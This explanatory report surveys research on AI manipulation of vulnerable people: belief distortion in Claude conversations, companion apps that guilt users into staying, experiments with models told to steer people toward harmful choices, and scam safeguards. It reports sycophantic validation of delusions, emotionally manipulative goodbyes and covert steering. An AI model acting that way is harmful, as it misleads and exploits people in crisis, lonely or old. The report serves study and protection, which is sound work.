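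Most conversations showed none of this. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Out of 1.5 million conversations, roughly 720 (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and roughly 270 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted action. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell it.

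The risk also depended on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Users' ratings suggest that the incentive in the simulated therapy experiment also exists in practice. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which the user had adopted a false belief; people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by saying they regretted it.

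This doesn't mean that Anthropic's training rewarded such answers. The researchers tested the kind of model that companies use to score answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 test prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of harmful ones.

The links between users' characteristics and harm are correlations, and the measurements are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. The model also judged both the user and the harm from the same text. Someone who writes that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance could score highly on both deference and distorted judgement, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Deferential users may also be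 more likely to come back and say that they followed the advice.

### People in a crisis or prone to delusions

In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs usually came from Claude agreeing with users, and rarely from Claude inventing false information. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Other users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude agreed. Typically the user asked for validation, received it and then built a larger claim on it.

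Some of these users then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most continued to express belief rather than regret. The transcripts can't show whether Claude caused a delusion, since someone who thinks a neighbour is spying on them may have thought so for years. But Claude's agreement could make matters worse by giving that person a reason not to see a doctor.

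In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are estimates of how many people may be in a crisis, not how many ChatGPT has harmed, and some of them may have got useful help.

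People who feel worse seem more likely to turn to chatbots. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on chatbots. A chatbot that handles distress badly would therefore affect the people least able to cope with it more often than a random sample of users would suggest.

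### Companions that try to stop users from leaving

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so longer conversations can earn them more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

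Five of the six apps gave emotionally manipulative replies 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app can work without these tactics.

The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. The participants could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. The effect size in the table is the difference, in standard deviations, between the number of messages participants sent after each type of reply and the number they sent after a neutral goodbye. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

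| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
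| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Replies that appeal to guilt kept people longer, but guilt doesn't seem to be the reason. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggest that they stayed out of curiosity when the app hinted it had more to say, and out of anger when it used the other tactics. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves, either. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

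The harm in this experiment was small. An extra 82 seconds every night would add up to about eight hours a year. The participants were ordinary adults with no bond to the chatbot, so the results don't show who is most susceptible. Guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The results did not differ between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier chat, but neither is long enough to show the effect of a year-long bond.

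Heavy users probably see more of these replies. On the three chat services that De Freitas and colleagues examined, people were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations, and in very long ones more than half did. Companies also have little reason to drop the most effective tactic, the hint about missing something. In another experiment, people who read that hint were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral goodbye.

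### Children and teenagers

Children start using these systems early. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The survey found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Among 13-year-olds, 73% had used one. Children who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour with it.

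Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for emotional reasons depend on how the survey question is worded. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and that most don't tell their parents. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it either as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That wording is broad enough to include a boy who asks ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades will be all right.

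In the JED survey, young people who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, says the data can't show whether AI contributes to the distress or whether distressed students turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux, who did not work on the survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both.

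The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The allegations are unproven, and a single case can't show how common such harm is, but it shows how severe the harm could be.

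Most children don't seem strongly attached to AI. Only 11% of teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute survey said they enjoyed it a lot, and 4% of all the children surveyed chose ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. So the danger is probably concentrated among the minority who use it in distress, and age alone doesn't identify them well.

### Do companions attract lonely people or make people lonelier?

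Loneliness also predicts falling victim to some kinds of fraud, but a companion, unlike a scammer, may help relieve it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) finds that these apps ease loneliness, and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the effect as comparable to talking to a person. Companions also aren't necessarily addictive. In a trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

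Longer studies are less encouraging. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no clear effect on how connected they later felt. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely, which depends on one question.

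Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start tended to remain intensive users, and sustained intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The effect was tiny, with a user one standard deviation above average in initial intensity ending up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through this route. Sustained users also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain the difference. But the researchers measured that time and well-being in the same survey, so low well-being might equally have led people to spend less time with others.

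An average this small could hide larger effects on people with few friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. An hour with an app may replace the only conversation of the day for someone with one friend, while someone with a busy social life may give up only an hour of television.

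Why people use AI may matter more than who they are. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 American adults for about 14 months. People who had earlier used AI at least partly to escape problems or for company scored about half a point higher a year later on a five-point scale of problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Using AI to manage feelings or difficulties explained more of this link than how often people used it. However, this measure overlaps with the measure of problematic use, which also counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

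Loneliness at the start of the study did not predict problematic use (correlation 0.03), but loneliness at the end was correlated with it (0.29). This is consistent with problematic use making people lonelier, though something else, such as a divorce, could cause both. Only seven participants scored above the middle of the problematic use scale, so few had a serious problem. The 35 people who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental health condition than those who stayed, so the study may have lost some of those most at risk.

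In a 2024 experiment, researchers had assigned some of the same participants to talk to an AI about personal and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks, while others used AI as usual. Those assigned to talk to the AI became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in loneliness or problematic use. Five weeks of assigned use therefore doesn't seem to do lasting harm to most people, but we can infer little from this about people who choose to talk to a companion for years.

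Vulnerable people probably seek out these systems more often than the systems make people vulnerable. This distinction matters less when a companion is manipulative, because lonely people are valuable customers whether or not the app made them lonely.

### Older adults

Older people use these systems less than younger people do, but many have tried them. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 55% of Americans over 50 had used AI chatbots or voice assistants. It also mentions a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone.

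GrandGuard tests whether models notice risks that are greater for older users. For example, instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark are more dangerous for someone who falls easily. The researchers gave 10 models the same 500 risky requests. To pass, an answer had to mention the age-related risk and avoid enabling the harm.

| Model | Failed at least one requirement | Failed both |
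|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.4% | 28.2% |

Most failures were partial, and some answers may have given safe advice without mentioning age, which a fit 65-year-old might prefer. The test measures how models reply, not whether anyone follows the advice, and much of it concerns careless help rather than manipulation. It shows that many models protected older users poorly, but not that older people are easier to manipulate than younger ones. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

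One finding suggests that older people may have more trouble controlling their use. In the study by Suh and colleagues, age was the only personal characteristic that predicted problematic use, and older participants reported more of it. But only 14 of the 114 participants were over 55 and only four were over 65, and the researchers call their results on personal characteristics inconclusive.

Better safeguards are possible. When Fan and colleagues added a program that checks each request for age-related risks before the model answers, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate rose from 39.6% to 91.8%. Such a program has to recognise from the conversation that the user is old or frail, and a company that wanted to exploit older users could use the same information to find them.

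## Does the situation matter more than the person?

The situation seems to matter more than the person among the mostly healthy adults who take part in online experiments. What the AI is trying to do, and whether a person engages with it at all, have had clearer effects than age, education or personality. But these experiments include very few people from the groups at highest risk in studies of fraud and elder abuse, so we can't conclude from them that personal differences are small in the population as a whole.

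### Vulnerable groups or vulnerable moments

European law mostly treats vulnerability as a property of identifiable groups. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban, in force since February 2025, applies only if the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion doesn't have to be deliberate.

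In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission accepts that a temporary situation such as unemployment or heavy debt can count. It excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(a) might still protect a lonely user, since it bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but again only where significant harm is likely.

Defining vulnerable users by group is practical because companies and regulators can check who belongs. A company may know that a user is 82 but not that another user's marriage ended last week. However, group membership is a poor guide to how exposed a particular person is. Protecting older users as a group covers an alert 82-year-old with a careful accountant but misses a lonely 45-year-old man who talks to a companion app every night.

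Martha Fineman, an American legal scholar, argued in 2008 that vulnerability is a universal and permanent part of being human. Anyone can fall ill, lose a job or come to depend on others. In her view, people differ mainly in how much resilience they get from institutions such as families, employers and the state. She also argued that labelling some groups as vulnerable stigmatises them and makes everyone else appear self-sufficient.

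In 2009, the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed replacing labels with "layers" of vulnerability. A person can have several layers at once, and can gain or lose each one. For example, a 78-year-old widow may have one layer because her memory is failing, another because her children live abroad, and a third because she has just sold her house and has the money in her current account. She loses the third layer when she moves the money somewhere harder to reach, even though her age hasn't changed.

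Natali Helberger and colleagues applied similar ideas to online commerce in a paper on "digital vulnerability". They argue that every consumer is vulnerable online, because companies design what people see, watch how they respond and adjust the design. A company that can do this can look for, or create, the moments when someone is easiest to influence, without needing to know which group that person belongs to.

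One objection to the universal view is that if everyone is vulnerable, regulators can't use vulnerability to decide whom to help first. Luna's layers avoid this problem because some people have more layers, or worse ones, than others.

If vulnerability is mainly a trait of certain groups, personal characteristics should predict who changes their mind in an experiment where everyone has the same conversation. If it is a state that anyone can enter, changing the conversation should affect most kinds of people.

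### The same AI on money, politics and health

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, and in public policy they gave their opinion of a proposal.

Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

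The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change after talking to the AI with the odds after reading the cards. In finance, 327 people switched to the fund that the manipulative version favoured, and 175 who could have switched did not. Among people who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not:

*(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44*

The table gives the results for the manipulative version, with percentages calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards. "Strengthened" means someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

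| Topic | Change | After cards | After manipulative AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

The AI had the most influence in finance and the least in health, as measured by odds ratio. The order was the same for the version told not to deceive, which strengthened people's preferences in health less often than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73).

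This ranking depends partly on the cards. After talking to the manipulative AI, people strengthened their view more often on health (59%) than on finance (49%). Finance still has the higher odds ratio because the finance cards had so little effect. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

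Finance still stands out. It had the highest share of people who switched sides, and it was the only topic in which the AI clearly made people more willing to commit money. After talking to the manipulative version, 62% put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52% after the cards.

It is less clear that manipulation caused these changes. In the policy conversations, the manipulative version used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages and the other version in 8.8%, yet the two changed people's views and behaviour about equally. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change. Much of the AI's influence may therefore have been ordinary persuasion.

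Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to act on them, for instance by giving up part of their bonus. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the task as a whole but can't show whether AI influences them more or less. The funds, policies and bonuses also differed between countries.

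### Harmful advice about money and feelings

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was bad for the person who followed it. They assigned 233 adults to either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but a costly subscription.

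Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI for about ten exchanges and rated them again. A neutral AI tried to help. A manipulative AI had instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third AI had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. All three ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores.

| Decisions | Neutral AI | Manipulative AI | Manipulative AI with tactics |
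|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option, either from the good one or from another harmful one. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for finance. The list of tactics made no clear difference, so a hidden goal alone was enough to sway participants.

In a study by Sabour and colleagues, a manipulative AI raised the rate of harmful changes by 33 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 points for emotional ones, compared with a neutral AI. The AI's aim therefore mattered a great deal, and the topic made little difference to how much harm that aim added. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money, perhaps because they think of AI as objective, but harmful changes were more common in the financial decisions even with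 the neutral AI.

Few participants commented on any hidden motive. Of those who discussed emotional decisions with the manipulative AI, 8% mentioned signs of influence and 86% called the AI helpful. For financial decisions, 13% mentioned such signs, rising to 29% when the AI had the list of tactics. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so more participants may have been suspicious.

Personal characteristics predicted little. For each type of decision, financial and emotional, the statistical model included 24 estimates for characteristics such as age, sex, education, personality, social support and trust in AI. Only one of the 24 was statistically significant in each case. People with higher self-esteem made better financial decisions, and people who felt more bound to return favours and follow social norms made better emotional ones. Chance alone would produce about two significant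 results among 48 estimates.

The study was too small to detect moderate differences, so personality may still matter. The model scored each decision from −1 for a harmful change to +1 for a good one. The manipulative AI lowered the financial score by 0.59. A ten-point difference in self-esteem corresponded to a difference of about 0.2, a third as much, which would be important if it were real. Age had no visible effect, but participants were about 31 on average, so this is little evidence about people of 80.

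The model also estimated which people made worse decisions overall, including with the neutral AI. To find out who is easier to manipulate, researchers would have to test whether the manipulative AI had a larger effect on some people than on others, and that takes many more participants.

### Differences between people in larger studies

Studies of political persuasion have enough participants to detect smaller differences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from British adults in three experiments. A conversation with an AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The larger shift may partly reflect how much room they had to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10.

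The researchers also tested personalisation. Some of the AIs knew the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also learned from data on age, gender and party. This information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. It should have helped much more if people differed greatly in which arguments work on them. Telling the AIs to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling them to be persuasive, about five times the average gain from personalisation.

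Other research is mostly consistent with this. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the individual persuade much better than a single generic message. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

Personal information can still help a manipulator despite these results. The experiments tested whether it improves an argument about politics, but scammers also use it to choose their targets and their story. Knowing that a woman's husband died last month may not help someone persuade her about train fares, but a romance scammer could infer that she may be lonely, and a fake lawyer could infer that she may be expecting an inheritance.

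*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Two of the 14 listener characteristics it tested changed the size of AI's lead over humans. The lead was larger among people who agreed less at the start (8.7 points, compared with 3.7 among those who agreed more) and slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 compared with 5.4).

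The test shows that AI is more persuasive than humans with most kinds of people, but it doesn't show that all kinds of people are equally persuadable. Suppose AI moves one group by 20 points and humans move it by 14, while AI moves another group by 10 and humans move it by 4. AI's lead is six points in both groups, but AI moves the first group twice as far.

In one of these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. This cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, which eliminated its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Participants also had trouble recognising falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

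### Covert influence and open argument

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had to discuss the topic on which the AI tried to influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a trial closer to everyday use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

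Eight weeks of covert influence moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation's effect was still more than ten times as large.

One likely reason is that people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, so there are few opportunities for covert influence. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

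This is reassuring about politics but less so about other subjects. Someone who asks an assistant every week what to buy, or every night whether their friends really like them, raises the relevant topic themselves. How often they ask determines how often the assistant has a chance to influence them, and this differs between people. An experiment that gives everyone one conversation of similar length removes that difference.

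### Who is missing from the experiments

Most of these studies used paid volunteers from online platforms, who can use a computer, follow instructions and type for ten minutes or more. Sabour and colleagues accepted only adults and excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, to avoid distressing them. This precaution was sensible, but it removed many of the people most likely to be vulnerable. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited only adults.

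Even a large sample of the public would contain few people in a severe crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the 10,101 people in the DeepMind experiments would include about 15, or about one for every two groups when divided among three topics, three countries and three versions of the task. The AI could have had a very large effect on these people without visibly changing any average.

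Studies that do include such people sometimes find large differences. In the Chicago test with an invented government agency, people with dementia who spoke to the caller were much more likely than the others to comply. The caller was human and few people with dementia spoke to them, but a study of only healthy adults in their thirties could not detect this difference.

The design of the experiments also favours the situation over the person. Researchers can make situations differ as much as ethics allows, for example by comparing a helpful AI with one instructed to cause harm, but they can't make their volunteers differ as much. If the AI's instructions have a large effect and self-esteem has a small one, this may be partly because the instructions varied more in the study.

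The low stakes and lack of pressure could bias the results in either direction. Participants in the DeepMind and fundraising experiments risked at most a few dollars or pounds, so they had little reason to check a claim or ask a relative, and may have given in more easily than they would with their savings. But nobody threatened them with arrest or spent two months winning their affection, so they may have given in less easily than they would under those pressures.

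The effects can also last longer outside the laboratory. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their political conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who sends their savings to a scammer may also change their mind later, but they won't get the money back.

A fairer comparison would vary both the person and the situation. Researchers could repeat the Chicago test with an AI agent as the caller, recruit enough people with and without dementia to compare the two groups, and randomly decide whether the agent makes one polite request or keeps calling back. If persistence made little difference to most people but a large difference to people with dementia, neither the person nor the situation alone would explain who gave in.

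## Who can step in, and who has nobody to do so?

Banks and police have the clearest record of stopping scams, because they can delay the payment even while the victim believes the scammer. Relatives often learn of a scam too late. The evidence that people can learn to resist manipulation comes only from short experiments. People who confide only in an AI have almost nobody who can step in.

The table lists possible guardians in the order in which an attempt usually meets them.

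| Guardian | What it can see | When it can act | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or AI provider | Accounts, patterns of contact and sometimes messages | Before or during contact | People whose contact moves to another service, or whose assistant's operator profits from the manipulation |
| Phone or computer | Incoming calls, messages and links | As the contact arrives | People who already trust the sender |
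| The user | Whatever the scammer or agent shows them | Until the payment | People whose agent acts without asking |
| Family and friends | What the user tells them or they happen to notice | Often only after the first payments | People who are ashamed or have nobody close |
| Bank | Payments, but rarely the conversation | Just before the money leaves, and briefly afterwards | People who pay in cryptocurrency |
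| Police | Reports, and accounts linked to known scams | Usually after the first payments | People who never report |

### Platforms and devices

A platform can stop a scam before the target has to resist it. Singapore has ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, and its police cut off 47,500 phone lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines in the first half of 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), scams that began with a phone call fell 49% from the same period of 2025, and those that began on Facebook fell 36%. Scams that began on messaging platforms fell only 2%, and those on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose 17%.

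Overall, scam cases fell by 14% and losses by 18%. Singapore introduced many measures at about the same time, so we can't tell from these figures which of them worked. Some scammers may have moved from telephones to marketplaces. The increase on Carousell may also reflect a craze for Pokémon cards, since scams involving the cards rose from 279 to 605.

A phone can help by showing whether a call is genuine. Singapore's major banks now send a notification through their apps when they call a customer, so a customer who gets a call without one has a reason to hang up. This works even if an AI imitates a bank employee perfectly, as long as the customer knows to check for the notification. Antivirus software is less useful, because in 81% of Singapore's reported scams the victims made the transfers themselves.

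An AI provider can see more than a phone company because it has both sides of every conversation with its model. But it sees nothing if the scammer runs the model on their own computer.

### Can people learn to resist?

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute game in which people act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate good answers and choose the replies that a reward system prefers. The game includes examples of manipulation and shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

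The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without naming a particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the AI's odds of success by 42%.

In the video group, 32.4% of the people whom the AI asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. If the average effect applies to them, the game would lower this to about 22%:

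- Odds without the game: 0.324 ÷ 0.676 ≈ 0.48
- Odds with the game: 0.48 × 0.58 ≈ 0.28
- Share who pay: 0.28 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 22%

The reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Fewer people in the game group also gave to charity, so the game may have made people more reluctant to give in general instead of teaching them to recognise manipulation. There is some evidence that it did teach this skill, because among people who paid, those in the game group gave more to the charity and less to the AI without a cause than those in the video group. The game raised people's scores for knowledge of AI, but those scores didn't explain who resisted.

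Participants knew no real money would change hands, and nobody retested them weeks later. The game therefore looks promising against a brief request, but there is no evidence yet that it would protect someone through two months of romance-baiting.

Warnings have had weaker results. Fan and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive, and in HAT-Lab most participants missed the attack even with an alert. Singapore has instead had people practise with automated callers that imitate scammers posing as officials. About 5,000 people had taken part by August 2026, but the police brief doesn't report whether they became harder to deceive.

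### Why company often fails to protect

In *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*, Parti (2023) analysed an October 2020 survey of 2,589 American adults about six common scams. Victims under 55 made up 35.3% of the sample and victims aged 55 and over made up 12.9%, but these shares depend partly on how many people of each age took part. Within the age groups, 52.8% of younger people and 40.4% of older people counted as victims.

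"Victim" is a broad term in this survey, because several questions asked only whether the person had received a certain kind of call or email, such as a request to "verify" personal details. It is unlikely that nearly half of all adults lost money to these scams within a year, so the survey is better evidence about who encounters scams than about who loses money to them.

Some possible protections differed by age:

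- **Technical safeguards.** Younger victims more often covered their webcam, froze their credit or used identity theft monitoring. Older victims more often had antivirus software (79.8%, compared with 65.9%). In both age groups, victims had more safeguards than non-victims, perhaps because some added them afterwards.
- **Work.** Older people with full-time jobs reported four of the six scams more often than retired people did, including romance scams. Parti suggests that they may spend more time near a computer or feel more confident about spending money.
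- **Household.** Older single parents were less likely to be victims than older people in other households, including those with a partner and children.

The household result is surprising. Parti suggests that some of these people are grandparents raising grandchildren on a tight budget, who avoid any risk. If so, responsibility for a child protects them even without another adult watching over them. But single parents of all ages made up only 7% of the sample, so the result is probably based on only a few older people.

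The age groups differed most in whom they told. Among older victims, 64.1% had told nobody, compared with 14.0% of younger victims, and relatives were among the people older victims were least likely to tell. Some of this silence may be harmless, since someone who deletes a fake bank email has little reason to mention it.

Shame probably explains some of the rest. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it can deter victims from coming forward, although one in four American adults told Gallup they had been scammed at some time. Older people may have another reason not to come forward, since Parti notes that some hide cognitive problems to keep control of their money.

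Living with others made no difference among known fraud victims, perhaps because relatives can't help if they don't hear about the fraud. But in a 1995 AARP survey that Parti cites, victims of telemarketing fraud were more likely to live alone than other people their age.

A capable guardian has to notice the attempt, recognise it as a scam, and either stop the payment or change the victim's mind. A husband in the next room may know only that his wife has a new friend. Adult children may not recognise the danger when a parent's memory has only begun to fail, which is when DeLiema's model puts the risk of fraud highest. Even someone who recognises the scam may be unable to stop it, like the bank president and the FBI agent who failed to convince the 82-year-old engineer.

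### What bank staff and delays can do

Bank staff can question a customer just before the money leaves. In a study of 1,816 bank employees, Virginia Tech researchers compared those who had taken AARP's BankSafe training course with a control group. Over six months, trained employees kept $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts and untrained employees kept $54,384, according to AARP (2019). AARP says the trained group saved 12 times as much per employee.

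A single case may account for much of that difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* mentions one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If the total includes this customer, trained employees saved all other customers about $401,000 combined, and their advantage per person falls from 12 times to about five times, which is still large. Trained employees also reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate of other employees, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*. But customers who bank only by phone or computer never meet these employees.

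Since October 2024, British law has also allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes specialist teams that talk to customers to "break the spell", but it gives no separate success rate for these calls or for delays. A delay probably helps most against scams that depend on panic, since someone who has trusted a false investment adviser for two months will probably still trust him three days later.

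Scammers also prepare victims for the bank's questions. The law firm Foot Anstey points out in *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement* that British refund rules don't require customers to be honest with their bank, even though scammers may have told them to lie.

Some American financial firms ask customers to name a **trusted contact**, whom the firm may call if it suspects exploitation but who can't move the money. This helps customers who have someone honest to name, but not those who have nobody. If the contact is stealing from the customer, the call reveals the firm's suspicions to the thief.

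### Do refunds protect people?

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000, with the victim's bank and the receiving bank each paying half. Sharing the cost gives both banks a reason to prevent these scams.

Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. In the first year, losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

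The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. The banks with the highest fraud rates beforehand improved the most, which makes sense if the rule worked, because they had the most to pay. But banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

Some fraud probably also moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses through those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. That is more than half the size of the fall in domestic losses, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because they count scams by different dates.

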